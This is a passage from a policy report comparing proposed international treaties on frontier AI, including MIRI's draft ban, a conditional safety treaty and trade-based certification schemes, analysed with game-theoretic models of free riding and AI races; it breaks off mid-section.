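The new agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the monitoring and propose changes to the technical limits. An Executive Council would oversee it, with the United States and China as its only members at first. The Council would act by consensus, and either member could veto the agency's decisions. In an emergency, the agency's director-general could immediately change a threshold or the boundaries of restricted research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. The earlier version of the treaty is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book on which MIRI's argument rests. Its *Article IV* would have let two-thirds of the Council grant exceptions to the training limits.

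The vetoes make the draft more acceptable to Washington and Beijing, but they weaken its most important part, checking whether those two countries comply. Any party can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice to a suspected site, and the host must give access within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But that decision needs consensus, so China and the United States could each block an inspection on its own territory. Each could also block a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. MIRI expects both countries to rely on their own intelligence services as well, and the draft obliges the agency to share everything it learns with them.

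Every other party would give up considerable control over its own policy without getting a vote. Amendments take effect once the Council agrees, so the United States and China could change the duties of all the other parties. A Dutch company that wanted to sell a lithography machine to a South Korean chipmaker would need approval from both governments, even if the Netherlands and South Korea had joined the treaty. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips the parties make each year. MIRI leaves room for more Council members, and the countries that supply essential equipment would have good reason to demand a seat.

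### States outside the treaty

Non-parties would struggle to obtain hardware. Article VI requires parties to refuse by default to sell them AI chips or the equipment for making those chips. Sales of other advanced chips to non-parties would need the agency's permission. The draft counts any chip made with 28-nanometre or finer technology as advanced, which includes many chips used in ordinary electronics. A country that stayed out could therefore depend on an agency it had no part in to approve its imports of phone and car components.

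Companies in these countries could still rent computing power in a party's monitored data centres, although MIRI suggests that parties could end this too. Denying these countries chips keeps the hardware out of places that inspectors cannot enter. It also gives states a reason to join, because members can still buy chips and run existing models.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily sign the treaty. MIRI would copy the arrangement for nuclear material, under which Taiwan is not a party to the NPT but considers itself bound by its principles and accepts IAEA inspections.

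Article XII goes beyond trade by allowing a party to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. Except in emergencies, the party must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must state publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop, and it may not take territory or overthrow a government. The other parties promise not to retaliate.

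MIRI argues that states would probably carry out such attacks anyway, so written conditions would make them rarer and more limited. It cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, but a precedent is not a legal right. The draft invokes self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and a training run is not an armed attack in any ordinary sense. The Charter also prevails over other treaties, so the parties could not authorise each other to bomb a state that never agreed to the treaty. The safeguard against abuse is also weak, because the Council reviews each action by consensus and the United States or China could therefore block a finding against itself.

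### One company under both drafts

Suppose the safety institutes set the conditional treaty's threshold at 10^26 FLOP, and a company plans a training run of 9 × 10^25. The treaty would not require an audit. If the company rents its chips, the cloud provider would have to identify the company and report its compute use, so the authorities could see that the run is close to the threshold. National or EU law may require more. For instance, the model would be well above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

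The company decides on 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP instead. Its national institute has to approve a schedule of tests, and private auditors examine its security and management. The provisions do not clearly require a licence before training starts. Halfway through, the institute finds that the model can plan and carry out cyberattacks by itself. If the institute judges the risk unacceptable, the government must stop the work. If better safeguards satisfy the examiners, the company can presumably continue, and the provisions set no upper limit on what it may train later.

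Under MIRI's draft both plans would be illegal, so suppose the company cuts its run to 9 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the ban's threshold. On 1,000 H100s this would take about ten days. The chips must be in a declared facility, and before the run begins the company must give the agency all the training code, supervised access to the data and an estimate of the compute. The run can use only techniques on the agency's approved list. Two on-site inspectors, one American and one Chinese, must then both approve the run in writing. During training the agency can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause. A run below 10^22 FLOP would need none of this.

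A training run of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP is prohibited unless the agency grants an exception for a use such as medical technology or self-driving cars and neither Council member vetoes it. If a company goes ahead in secret, its government must halt the run and report it. The consequences could be severe, because the draft presumes that anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Even a start-up that was only overambitious could therefore face action under Article XII, although that action would have to be necessary and proportionate.

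| | Scholefield and colleagues | MIRI |
|---|---|---|
| What the draft limits | Models above an adjustable threshold, if examiners find unacceptable risk | Training above 10^24 FLOP, unmonitored chip clusters and some research |
| Who checks | National safety institutes and accredited private auditors | A new agency, with American and Chinese inspectors |
| Policy freedom | Wide: a party tests its own developers and can be stricter | Narrow for training, research and chips; wide for the use of existing models |

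### Do compute thresholds last?

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites studies estimating that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a developer could match Grok 4 with a legal training run of 10^24 FLOP less than six years after Grok 4's release, and at the fastest rate, after about eighteen months. A few years later, a cluster small enough to escape monitoring might be sufficient.

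This is why MIRI would restrict research, which it admits is normally a bad idea. Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, thinks governments could not hold AI back for more than a few months without some such restriction. Even a successful research ban would not catch everything, since a few people with ordinary computers might find a quite different way to build AI.

The conditional treaty has no research limits, so the institutes would have to keep lowering the threshold. Each reduction would bring in more developers, perhaps including universities, and the institutes would need more examiners. But an outdated threshold does less damage here, because it only determines which models the institutes examine, and a harmless model just above it would pass.

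Larger training runs are also no longer the only route to better models. GPT-5 broke OpenAI's pattern of training each new generation on roughly a hundred times more compute, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. "Reasoning" models improve by computing for longer when they answer a question. MIRI's draft places few limits on the use of existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not seem able to speed up AI research very much. Models have become far more capable since then, so negotiators who adopted the draft today would have to reconsider that choice. Monitoring what models do is harder than detecting training.

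Barnett points out that no one knows how to prove to another country that every copy of a model's weights has been deleted. The weights of the leading open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. This problem is worse for the conditional treaty because, if examiners order a pause after a model has become dangerous, the developer stops training but the model still exists. Testing at short intervals reduces this risk but does not remove it. A ban on training runs above a set limit avoids it if the limit is low enough.

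### Would governments accept the inspections?

Both drafts would require states to open some of their most valuable facilities to outsiders, and MIRI's would put Chinese inspectors in American data centres. MIRI and Barnett reply that enemies have accepted similar access before. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive inspections of nuclear sites in the 1991 START I treaty. Russia and other successor states had replaced the Soviet Union by the time the treaty took effect in 1994, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. The IAEA also has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world. For military and intelligence sites, MIRI's draft would allow more automated checks and less physical access. The precedents support MIRI and Barnett's reply, but unlike missile silos, data centres hold the private data of millions of people and companies.

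The automated checks are also less advanced than the drafts need. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough, such as chips that measure their own use or ways for developers to prove what they trained without revealing secrets. MIRI cites an estimate that it will take two to five years to develop chip security that could withstand a covert attack by a state. Until then, its draft relies on on-site inspectors or on switching the chips off. Research on verification now could make a later treaty easier to accept by reducing the need for intrusive inspections.

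Koopmanschap and Barten think that states could monitor known facilities and track new chips, because so few companies make them, but are much less confident that states could find small hidden clusters. Satellites can pick out very large data centres, but a facility near MIRI's 16-chip limit looks like any other building. To find one, states would have to depend on sales records, informers and whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum. The conditional treaty would depend less on these sources if its threshold were high, since only large clusters could reach it in a reasonable time.

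Some critics also fear that a system for tracking chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. MIRI accepts that this could happen but considers it the smaller danger, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence could give perhaps ten people unrivalled power. That argument will not persuade anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off, because they would be accepting definite harm from surveillance to prevent a concentration of power they consider speculative.

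World leaders are unlikely to agree to such inspections today, as Barnett concedes. MIRI would therefore begin with smaller steps. The United States and China would give notice of major training runs, test inspection methods together, and promise not to use AI to attack each other's power grids or hospitals.

### What would a ban give up?

MIRI acknowledges that under its draft the world would forgo useful AI capabilities, possibly for decades, that the United States would lose its technological lead, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. Existing models would stay in use, and the exceptions for medicine and other specific applications would preserve some progress. But many of the hoped-for benefits, especially in science, depend on more capable general models, which the draft rules out.

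The defence of the ban rests on the size of the possible loss. MIRI notes that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 percent, and argues that no government would accept such odds from a nuclear plant. If the figure is even roughly right, a delay of decades is reasonable. But the figure is based on personal judgements, and experts differ widely. Someone who puts the risk at one in ten thousand could sensibly reject the ban because of the diseases that better AI might cure in the meantime.

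The conditional treaty restricts developers much less, because they lose only the models that examiners stop. But it depends on examiners recognising danger in time, using tests that even the tests' own designers do not fully trust. MIRI's draft would certainly block some harmless models, while the conditional treaty might let a dangerous one through. A government's choice between them should depend on how likely it thinks an irreversible disaster is and whether it expects the tests to improve faster than the models.

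## Why would states stay out, and which designs change that?

A government can approve of every limit in a frontier AI treaty and still prefer to stay out. If other states restrain their developers, the risk falls for everyone, and a state that never joined benefits without restraining its own. This is free riding. It also hindered the climate talks, and most research on it concerns environmental treaties.

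*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) starts from the fact that no third party can enforce an agreement between states. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member must do better inside it than outside. Barrett found that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a resource.

### Ten states and a treaty of four

Suppose ten identical states could each restrain their AI developers. Each state that does so provides a benefit of 1 to every state, including itself, but gives up 3.5. A state that acts alone has a net loss of 2.5, so no state does. If all ten restrain their developers, each has a net gain of 10 − 3.5 = 6.5.

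If three states formed a treaty and decided together, each would get 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 from acting, so they would not act. With four members, each would get 4 − 3.5 = 0.5, so a treaty needs at least four members to have any effect.

Economists apply two stability tests to such a treaty. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) traces both tests to a 1983 study of price-fixing cartels. The internal test requires that no member can gain by leaving. The treaty of four passes because if one member left, the other three would stop restraining their developers, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 0.5. The external test requires that no outsider can gain by joining. The treaty of four passes this test too, because a fifth state would get only 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 by joining, but gets 4 by staying out and benefiting from the members' restraint without restraining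 its own developers. A treaty of five fails the internal test, since any member could gain 2.5 by leaving.

Each outsider gets eight times as much as a member. The ten states get 26 in total, compared with 65 if they all took part. With a hundred identical states, four would still sign and 96 would free ride, which is why Barrett's result is discouraging for problems that many countries share.

Because governments deal with each other for decades, they can threaten to punish a free rider later. Such threats can sustain full cooperation between two countries, but they may fail with three or more. In a treaty of five, for example, the members could threaten to abandon all restraint if anyone left. After a departure, the remaining four would lose 0.5 each by carrying out the threat, so they would probably agree to continue without the fifth. Barrett makes this point about renegotiation in *International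 Cooperation and the International Commons*.

### How a trade restriction creates a tipping point

Suppose each member of the treaty also restricts its trade with outsiders, which costs an outsider 0.6 per member and costs the members nothing. The next state to consider joining then faces these payoffs:

| States already in the treaty | If it stays out | If it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 − 2.4 = 1.6 | 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 |
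| 5 | 5 − 3.0 = 2.0 | 6 − 3.5 = 2.5 |
| 6 | 6 − 3.6 = 2.4 | 7 − 3.5 = 3.5 |
| 9 | 9 − 5.4 = 3.6 | 10 − 3.5 = 6.5 |

A treaty of four still does not grow, although a fifth state now gets only 0.1 more by staying out than by joining. Once five have joined, an outsider gains by joining too. But a treaty of five could still lose a member, because a state that expected nobody else to join would get 1.6 by leaving and 1.5 by staying. With six members, no member gains by leaving and every outsider gains by joining, so the treaty grows to ten. There are then no outsiders left to punish, and each state gets 6.5.

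The same restriction can therefore bring in every state or none, depending on how many join at the start. A minimum participation clause addresses this. If the treaty binds no state until six have ratified it, a state can ratify early without the risk of having to restrain itself under a treaty that stays small. Once the sixth ratifies, the other four have a reason to join.

In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) use a similar model and also tie the minimum to the tipping point. They see the same design in the treaties on ozone and on oil pollution at sea.

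They also tested it on people in a laboratory game. In one version, a single player's vote could link trade to the public good for the whole group. In the other, the link took effect only if the number of votes for it passed the tipping point. Groups tried the link more often under the first rule, but they succeeded more often and were better off overall under the second. In an earlier experiment, however, Barrett and Dannenberg (2017), in *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, found that many groups kept choosing a game in which players gained by free riding, even though groups that switched to a tipping game did better.

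A minimum participation clause can also work without trade restrictions, by making each state's decision matter more. If the treaty needed all ten states, any state that refused would get 0 instead of 6.5. But if nine had ratified, they could still get 5.5 each by going ahead without the tenth, so the tenth could refuse, expecting them to rewrite the clause and let it free ride. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice let states choose the minimum themselves. In their model, governments that know they will be tempted to free ride still agree to constrain themselves, but the resulting treaty covers only some of them.

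### When members also lose from lost trade

Restricting trade usually hurts both sides. Suppose each broken trade link lowers the member's payoff by 0.6, as well as the outsider's. In a treaty of six with four outsiders, each member would lose 2.4, and its gain from the treaty would fall from 2.5 to 0.1. The members would be tempted to keep their restraint on AI but lift the trade restrictions. An outsider that expected this would have no reason to join.

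A new member would also have to give up trade with the remaining outsiders, which makes joining less attractive. With these numbers, the treaty needs eight members instead of six before no member wants to leave and the outsiders want to join. Negotiators who ignored their own countries' losses would set the minimum too low.

Barrett argues that the ozone treaty succeeded because its members had their own reasons to carry out their threat to restrict trade with non-parties. If they had kept trading, production of the banned chemicals could have moved to those countries, and the members would have lost both the industry and the benefit of their own cuts. The threat was believable enough that they never had to carry it out. AI treaty members might have a similar motive if developers started moving their training runs to non-parties, because refusing to sell chips to those countries would then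 protect the benefits of the members' own restraint. Without such movement, refusing would mainly mean lost sales for chip companies.

Larger penalties do not solve this, because they usually cost more to impose. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when it would bring the largest gains, because deterring free riding then requires severe penalties.

### Nordhaus's climate club

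The best-known estimates of what trade penalties could achieve come from *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus 2015). In the proposed club, members keep their domestic price for carbon dioxide emissions at or above an agreed target and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus argues that a duty based only on the carbon in each product would do little, because most emissions come from things a country does not export. The United States, for example, exports less than 1 percent of its electricity. A tariff on AI services alone would likewise do little against a country that mostly used its AI at home.

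Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions, some of them single countries, and gave each its own emissions, costs of cutting them, climate damage and trade. He then used a computer to search for sets of members that no group of regions would want to change. He did this for 44 versions of the club, combining four target prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton with 11 tariff rates from zero to 10 percent.

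Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At $12.50 and $25, all or most regions joined even with a very low tariff. At $50, a 5 percent tariff was enough to secure nearly all the possible gains. At $100, some regions stayed out even with a 10 percent tariff. Canada joined in 88 percent of the versions with a tariff, the United States in 70 percent, China in 63 percent and India in 53 percent.

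One of Nordhaus's examples shows how the tariff changes a country's decision. The target is $25, and the United States is deciding whether to join after the other high-income countries have. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off without a tariff, but $44.1 billion better off with a 4 percent tariff. Avoiding the members' tariffs accounts for $15.6 billion of the change, and taxing imports from countries still outside accounts for the other $36.7 billion.

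Nordhaus's result is less encouraging for AI. In his model, a small tariff benefits the country that imposes it, so members are willing to carry out the threat, whereas refusing to sell chips hurts the seller. A general tariff against countries outside an AI treaty would be closer to the model, but governments would have to accept penalties on goods like cars and clothing for the sake of AI safety.

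Nordhaus also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate, and proposes changing trade law to forbid it. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt that countries would keep a promise not to retaliate. In their model, when outsiders can retaliate, the trade link either does nothing to stop free riding or creates a tipping point that the group may fail to reach. Differences between countries add to the uncertainty. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) modelled two groups of countries with different fuel demand and climate damage. In some cases an embargo held together a global agreement that would otherwise have collapsed, but in others it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

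### Strict duties or more members

Nordhaus's results also show a trade-off between a treaty's depth (how much it demands) and its breadth (how many states join). At medium tariff rates, a target carbon price of $100 produced a lower average carbon price worldwide than a target of $50. The stricter target was so expensive that most regions preferred to pay the tariff, which hardly hurt them because few members were left to charge it.

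The same happens in the ten-state example if the treaty sets a weaker duty, which costs each member 1.4 and is worth 0.5 to every state. With the original trade restriction, which costs members nothing, three members are now enough to bring in all the others, and each state gets 3.6. Full restraint by everyone would give each state 6.5, but a treaty on full restraint that started with only four members would leave them with 0.5 each and the outsiders with 1.6.

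The Kyoto Protocol is an example of this trade-off. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) recounts that after the United States announced it would not ratify, Canada and Japan insisted on generous credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and land. The concession kept them in but reduced what the treaty achieved. Canada's emissions in 2005 were still about 30 percent above its target. By contrast, nearly every country joined the earlier climate convention, which had soft commitments, and every member complied.

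Evidence from a wider range of treaties supports this. Nordhaus cites Barrett's review of existing treaties, which found that very few made countries contribute much more to a global public good than they would have anyway. Those few included outside penalties such as trade restrictions. Hoffman and colleagues' review of treaty effects offers a rough statistical check. It found that treaties from smaller forums tended to do better, but it did not measure how much each treaty demanded.

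This evidence doesn't prove that strict duties drive states away. Governments may write strict treaties mainly for problems they already want to solve, which would hide the effect, and weak ones for problems that are expensive to fix, which would exaggerate it. The ozone treaty was strict and nearly universal, though Barrett considers its starting conditions unusually favourable, partly because the companies that made the old chemicals were well placed to sell the substitutes.

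In a frontier AI treaty, the trade-off between strict obligations and wide membership is sharpest in the choice of compute threshold. MIRI's proposed ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would burden the leading AI countries far more than a duty to test models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so it would need much stronger inducements to attract the same members.

### Payments, shared benefits and easier terms

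Members can also pay states to join, but payments alone don't stop free riding. In the original example without trade restrictions, the first four members would gain a total of 4 if a fifth state joined. The fifth would need 2.5 to be no worse off than outside, so the four could pay 0.625 each and still gain. But each would then have 0.875, and could get 4 by leaving if the others carried on. Barrett finds that payments alone have almost no effect on what a self-enforcing treaty can achieve.

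Payments can still help when combined with penalties. From 1990 the ozone treaty compensated developing countries for the cost of complying, through a fund financed by rich countries. The fund had received $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett argues that this also made the threat of trade restrictions fairer, because a poor country that might have little interest in the problem would otherwise suffer for staying out. But the payments also created a new task, making sure that the rich countries paid.

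Negotiations over money can also split a treaty. Nordhaus imagines three countries that divide a gain of 300 equally, where any two can make an agreement. Two of them can propose 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third, and a majority can undo any new division in the same way. Nordhaus's climate club therefore has one carbon price and no payments among members, although he would exempt very poor countries.

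Access to technology is a more promising inducement for an AI treaty because members can withhold it from outsiders. If members shared models or computing power only with each other, an outsider would lose more with each state that joined, much as it does under the trade restriction. Scholefield and colleagues describe proposals for a joint AI laboratory and for sharing AI resources with states that are not at the frontier. They also cite a suggestion that sharing could appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. The inducement is weaker if companies publish comparable models for anyone to download.

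Easier terms can bring in states that could not afford the full duties at first. The ozone treaty gave developing countries looser initial limits but the same final targets as rich countries. The Kyoto Protocol set them no limits, even though emissions in some of them were growing fast. An AI treaty could give countries without frontier developers lighter reporting duties at little risk. If it also let them train models above the threshold, developers might move there, so any exemption from the training limit would have to be temporary or very narrow.

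### Is AI a free-riding problem?

In the ten-state example, each state's restraint is worth 1 whatever the others do. This assumption is reasonable for pollution and for ordinary cyberattacks by AI agents, but not for superintelligence, because one state outside the treaty could undo the restraint of the other nine.

Suppose instead that restraint is worth 10 to each state if all ten take part, and nothing otherwise. A state that expects the other nine to hold back gets 6.5 by doing the same and 0 by racing, so it wants to hold back. If it expects even one of them to race, it loses 3.5 by holding back. No state can free ride, because the others' restraint is worth nothing without its own. States stay out because they doubt that all the others will hold back, a situation known as an assurance problem or trust dilemma.

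*The Manhattan Trap*, a 2025 paper, argues that if building superintelligence carries a real chance of war, loss of control or political upheaval at home, the United States and China would each prefer that neither built it. The two could then settle into either mutual restraint or a race.

A strict minimum participation clause is believable when states face an assurance problem. When the problem was free riding, nine states would have gone ahead without the tenth. Here each of the nine would lose 3.5 by going ahead, so the tenth has no reason to expect them to. The clause would only need to cover states that could build a dangerous system. If there are few of them, negotiators have fewer governments to reassure, but any one of those governments can wreck the agreement.

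### The prize for coming first

The example leaves out the advantage a state might gain by racing while the others hold back. If that advantage is large enough, each state will race even if it trusts the others to hold back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does what is best for itself and all end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability, so in this model each country cuts it to the minimum. But the formula leaves out disasters that harm both countries, so it largely assumes this conclusion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that advocates of racing may overestimate the prize and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too.

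Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, includes both the prize and the disaster. The model has two countries, and these are one country's payoffs in its main example:

| | The other country pauses | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| It races | 3.2 | 1.0 |

Racing scores higher in both columns, so without an agreement both countries race and get 1.0, although both would prefer a mutual pause. Gan chose the numbers for illustration, assuming a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do.

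Gan's result depends heavily on the assumed risk of catastrophe when only one country races. If that risk were above 34 percent, with the formula and other numbers unchanged, racing alone would no longer be worthwhile. Each country would then want to pause as long as the other did, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance problem. Whether governments need penalties or mainly reassurance is therefore partly a matter of how dangerous they think it is for one country to race alone.

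Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, map this dependence more fully. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and vary how bad the catastrophe would be, how much the winner would gain, how far one country leads, and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence. When losing control would do very great harm, both countries pause out of self-interest. When the harm would be small compared with the winner's gain, both race. Two other situations fall in between. One is an assurance problem, and in the other the leader would pause but the country behind would race to overtake it.

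In this model, a pause is easier if the prize is smaller or if there is some uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing, and cite surveys showing public concern. In one 2023 poll, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. But public concern may not change what leaders do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable.

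### What would keep racing states in an agreement?

The race models suggest that faster safety research would help. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety advances at a steady speed. Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm moves ahead of safety. At low risk the firms race, and at high risk racing stops being stable. At intermediate risk, both racing and a safe pace are stable, and a firm cannot bring about the safe pace by slowing down alone.

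In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, this middle range runs from a risk measure of 0.5 to 1 when safety advances half as fast as a firm can develop AI. When safety advances nine-tenths as fast, the range runs from 0.1 to 0.2, so restraint becomes possible at much lower risk. They modelled companies but think the results might apply to the United States and China. A treaty that funded joint safety research could therefore make its own limits easier to keep.

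Hidden progress has the opposite effect. The longer a firm can conceal its best models, the larger the lead it can build before its rival responds, so cheating becomes more attractive. Inspections reduce the temptation even if they miss some violations. In Gan's example, a country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody notices in time and 1.0 if the other side finds out and resumes racing. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of timely detection reaches about 32 percent. Relying on that detection rate would still be risky, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

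Each country also has to find the monitoring worth its cost. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarts can catch up with the paused leader. In Gan's example, catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause but less than six after two years. Inspectors therefore have to find violations faster, which costs more. After about 19 months, the cost exceeds what the countries gain from the agreement. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months, while doubling it means the countries would never agree.

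Designers can also reduce what a state would gain by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) compares agreements by how much the first state to break one would increase its chance of winning the race. An agreement that relies only on verification can look unstable by this measure, because a member could suddenly restart development. Sharing the benefits of AI reduces the advantage of winning. A country that comes second still receives useful technology, so it loses less by holding back, and the model of Roussel and colleagues suggests that a pause then becomes easier to sustain.

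Rivals of equal strength are the hardest to keep in a treaty. Roussel and colleagues find that the temptation to race is greatest when two countries are evenly matched. In Gan's model, a follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for affordable monitoring to deter it. A treaty may therefore be easier to agree while one country has a clear lead, provided the other does not see the pause as a way to keep it behind.

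## How could a treaty use trade to bring in countries that stay out?

A treaty on frontier AI could threaten countries that stay out with the loss of chips, foreign customers or both. The fullest plan for using both threats is in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023), which proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO). Under its system of jurisdictional certification, the IAIO would certify countries rather than companies, based on their oversight of AI. Certified countries would restrict their AI trade with the rest.

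### From a national licence to a closed market

Under the plan, the leading AI countries would first have national regulators license their developers, and would help other countries set up similar agencies. A group of these countries would then create the IAIO, which would set minimum standards based on what they agree on. In Trager and colleagues' sketch, a country would have to license every model trained with more than about 10^24 FLOP, the companies that train such models, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. Military and intelligence systems would be exempt. MIRI's draft would ban training above the same compute threshold instead of requiring a licence.

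The IAIO would next audit each country, checking whether it had put the standards into law and whether its regulator could enforce them. National regulators, not the IAIO, would normally inspect companies, because governments with leading developers would fear that international inspectors might leak their algorithms. The drawback, as in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, is that each country would judge its own companies.

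Certified countries would then ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and ban exports of advanced chips and other inputs to those countries. A country would need a certificate to buy chips, but one that met every standard might still not get them, because governments could refuse a sale for other reasons. That somewhat weakens the incentive to get certified.

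The last element is optional, but the plan's strength depends on it. A country would have to write both bans into its law to keep its own certificate.

### Does this reverse the enforcement problem?

Refusing to sell chips loses the seller revenue, so each member would prefer to leave enforcement to the others. Trager and colleagues argue that their last rule largely reverses this incentive. Suppose a member earns $2 billion a year from selling chips to an uncertified country and $40 billion from AI trade with certified ones. If it keeps selling the chips, it loses its certificate and puts the $40 billion at risk, so it stops. Enforcement becomes the default, and governments that want to avoid it have to agree with each other to change the rules.

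This works well for small and medium-sized members, but someone still has to withdraw the certificate. If the United States kept selling chips to an uncertified ally, the IAIO would have to decertify the United States, and every other member would have to stop buying American AI services. Most of them would be tempted to overlook the breach, so the free-rider problem would recur in the decision to decertify.

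Trager and colleagues accept part of this. They think that if a few key markets left, the others might fall back on a version with voluntary bans, or the agreement might not survive. They also expect the stricter version to need more political will at the start. As evidence that compulsory enforcement can work, they point to shipping, where some international rules already require it.

### One uncertified country

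The IAIO might refuse to certify a middle-income country that has a large electronics industry, one company that trains models at 10^25 FLOP, and a regulator with no technical staff.

Chip suppliers in certified countries stop shipping to a country that stays out. The chips already there keep working, so a developer in that country notices little until it wants to train a larger model. The developer also loses its customers in certified countries. Regulators in those countries can enforce the ban on buying from it quite easily against banks and hospitals, which sign contracts and keep accounts, but less easily against individuals who pay for a chatbot through a foreign website.

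The government can respond by fixing its regulator. If it cannot afford a regulator, it can ask the IAIO to monitor its company directly, while the country's own courts impose any penalties. Aviation offers a precedent for such help. After a 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic found a serious safety problem, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and the country resolved the problem. Certification would be a fairly cheap way for a government in this position to get back into the market.

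A government that did not want to comply would look for goods that importers could not trace. Suppose its electronics companies use the uncertified model to lay out circuits and write software for a new phone. Importers could not tell this from the finished phone. Trager and colleagues mention the timber trade, where auditors check the records of every company that handles certified wood, and say similar methods exist for marking digital files. A mark may stay attached to a picture, but this method does not work when engineers take a model's advice on a circuit, because there is no file to mark.

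Negotiators of the ozone treaty faced much the same problem. Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol dealt with trade in the banned chemicals, goods containing them, and goods made with them.

| Ozone treaty | Closest AI equivalent | What an importing country could check |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs themselves | Access to an uncertified model | Contracts, payments and network records |
| Goods containing CFCs, such as refrigerators | A robot that runs the model | The robot's software |
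| Goods made with CFCs, such as electronics cleaned with them | A phone designed with the model's help | Little beyond the manufacturer's own records |

The parties banned imports of the chemicals and of some goods containing them. For goods made using CFCs, *Article 4*, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), only required them to decide by January 1994 whether a ban was feasible. A panel of experts they consulted found that residues would be very expensive to detect in some goods and undetectable in others, including electronics. The range of goods was also huge, and each contained or had used very little of the chemicals. In UNEP's *Decision V/17*, from 1993, the parties concluded that a ban was "not feasible" at that stage.

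AI would be harder still, because companies use it in almost every kind of work. An import ban that customs officers and regulators could enforce would probably cover products that run AI models and access to the models themselves, but not products merely designed with AI. The country in the example could then keep exporting its phones, so it would lose much less by staying out.

### What planes, ships and banks have in common

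Trager and colleagues base their design on three existing systems. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) audits how well states oversee their airlines. ICAO has little power to punish, but the American aviation regulator can bar airlines from the United States if their home country falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the European Union have related rules. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) also audits states, and ports can detain ships from countries that fail. The Financial Action Task Force, the third model, blacklists countries with weak laws against money laundering.

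The compliance figures look good. Trager and colleagues report 41 civil aviation accidents worldwide in 1944, the year of ICAO's founding convention, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. They also report that 76 percent of countries complied with the Financial Action Task Force's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. They give no such figure for shipping.

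Neither figure is strong evidence about the effect of certification itself. Aircraft, radar and weather forecasts all improved enormously after 1944, and Trager and colleagues attribute much of the safety gain to national regulators, airlines and airports working together. They also caution that money laundering is inherently hard to measure. A country can adopt all the recommended laws while criminals carry on as before. The 76 percent figure is better evidence that governments will change their laws to keep access to foreign banks, which is still useful to know when designing an AI treaty.

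They also cite the review by Hoffman and colleagues for the claim that treaties with a trade component are more likely to work, but the review did not find that adding trade bans to a safety treaty improves the treaty.

Planes and ships are also easier to control than AI, because they have to land or dock at known places where officials can stop them. Much of the trade in AI passes through no such place. Chips are the physical chokepoint, but Trager and colleagues concede that export controls would have to develop further to cope with software.

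### The Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2024) proposes a treaty built around that chokepoint. Its parties would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to states that an International AI Agency had found compliant with its safeguards. The proposal is modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose parties may export nuclear material only under IAEA safeguards. A state that later complied could buy chips again.

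An agreement on exports alone avoids most of the tracing problem, because officials have to follow chips and not the influence of a model on a phone. Belfield would introduce it in four phases:

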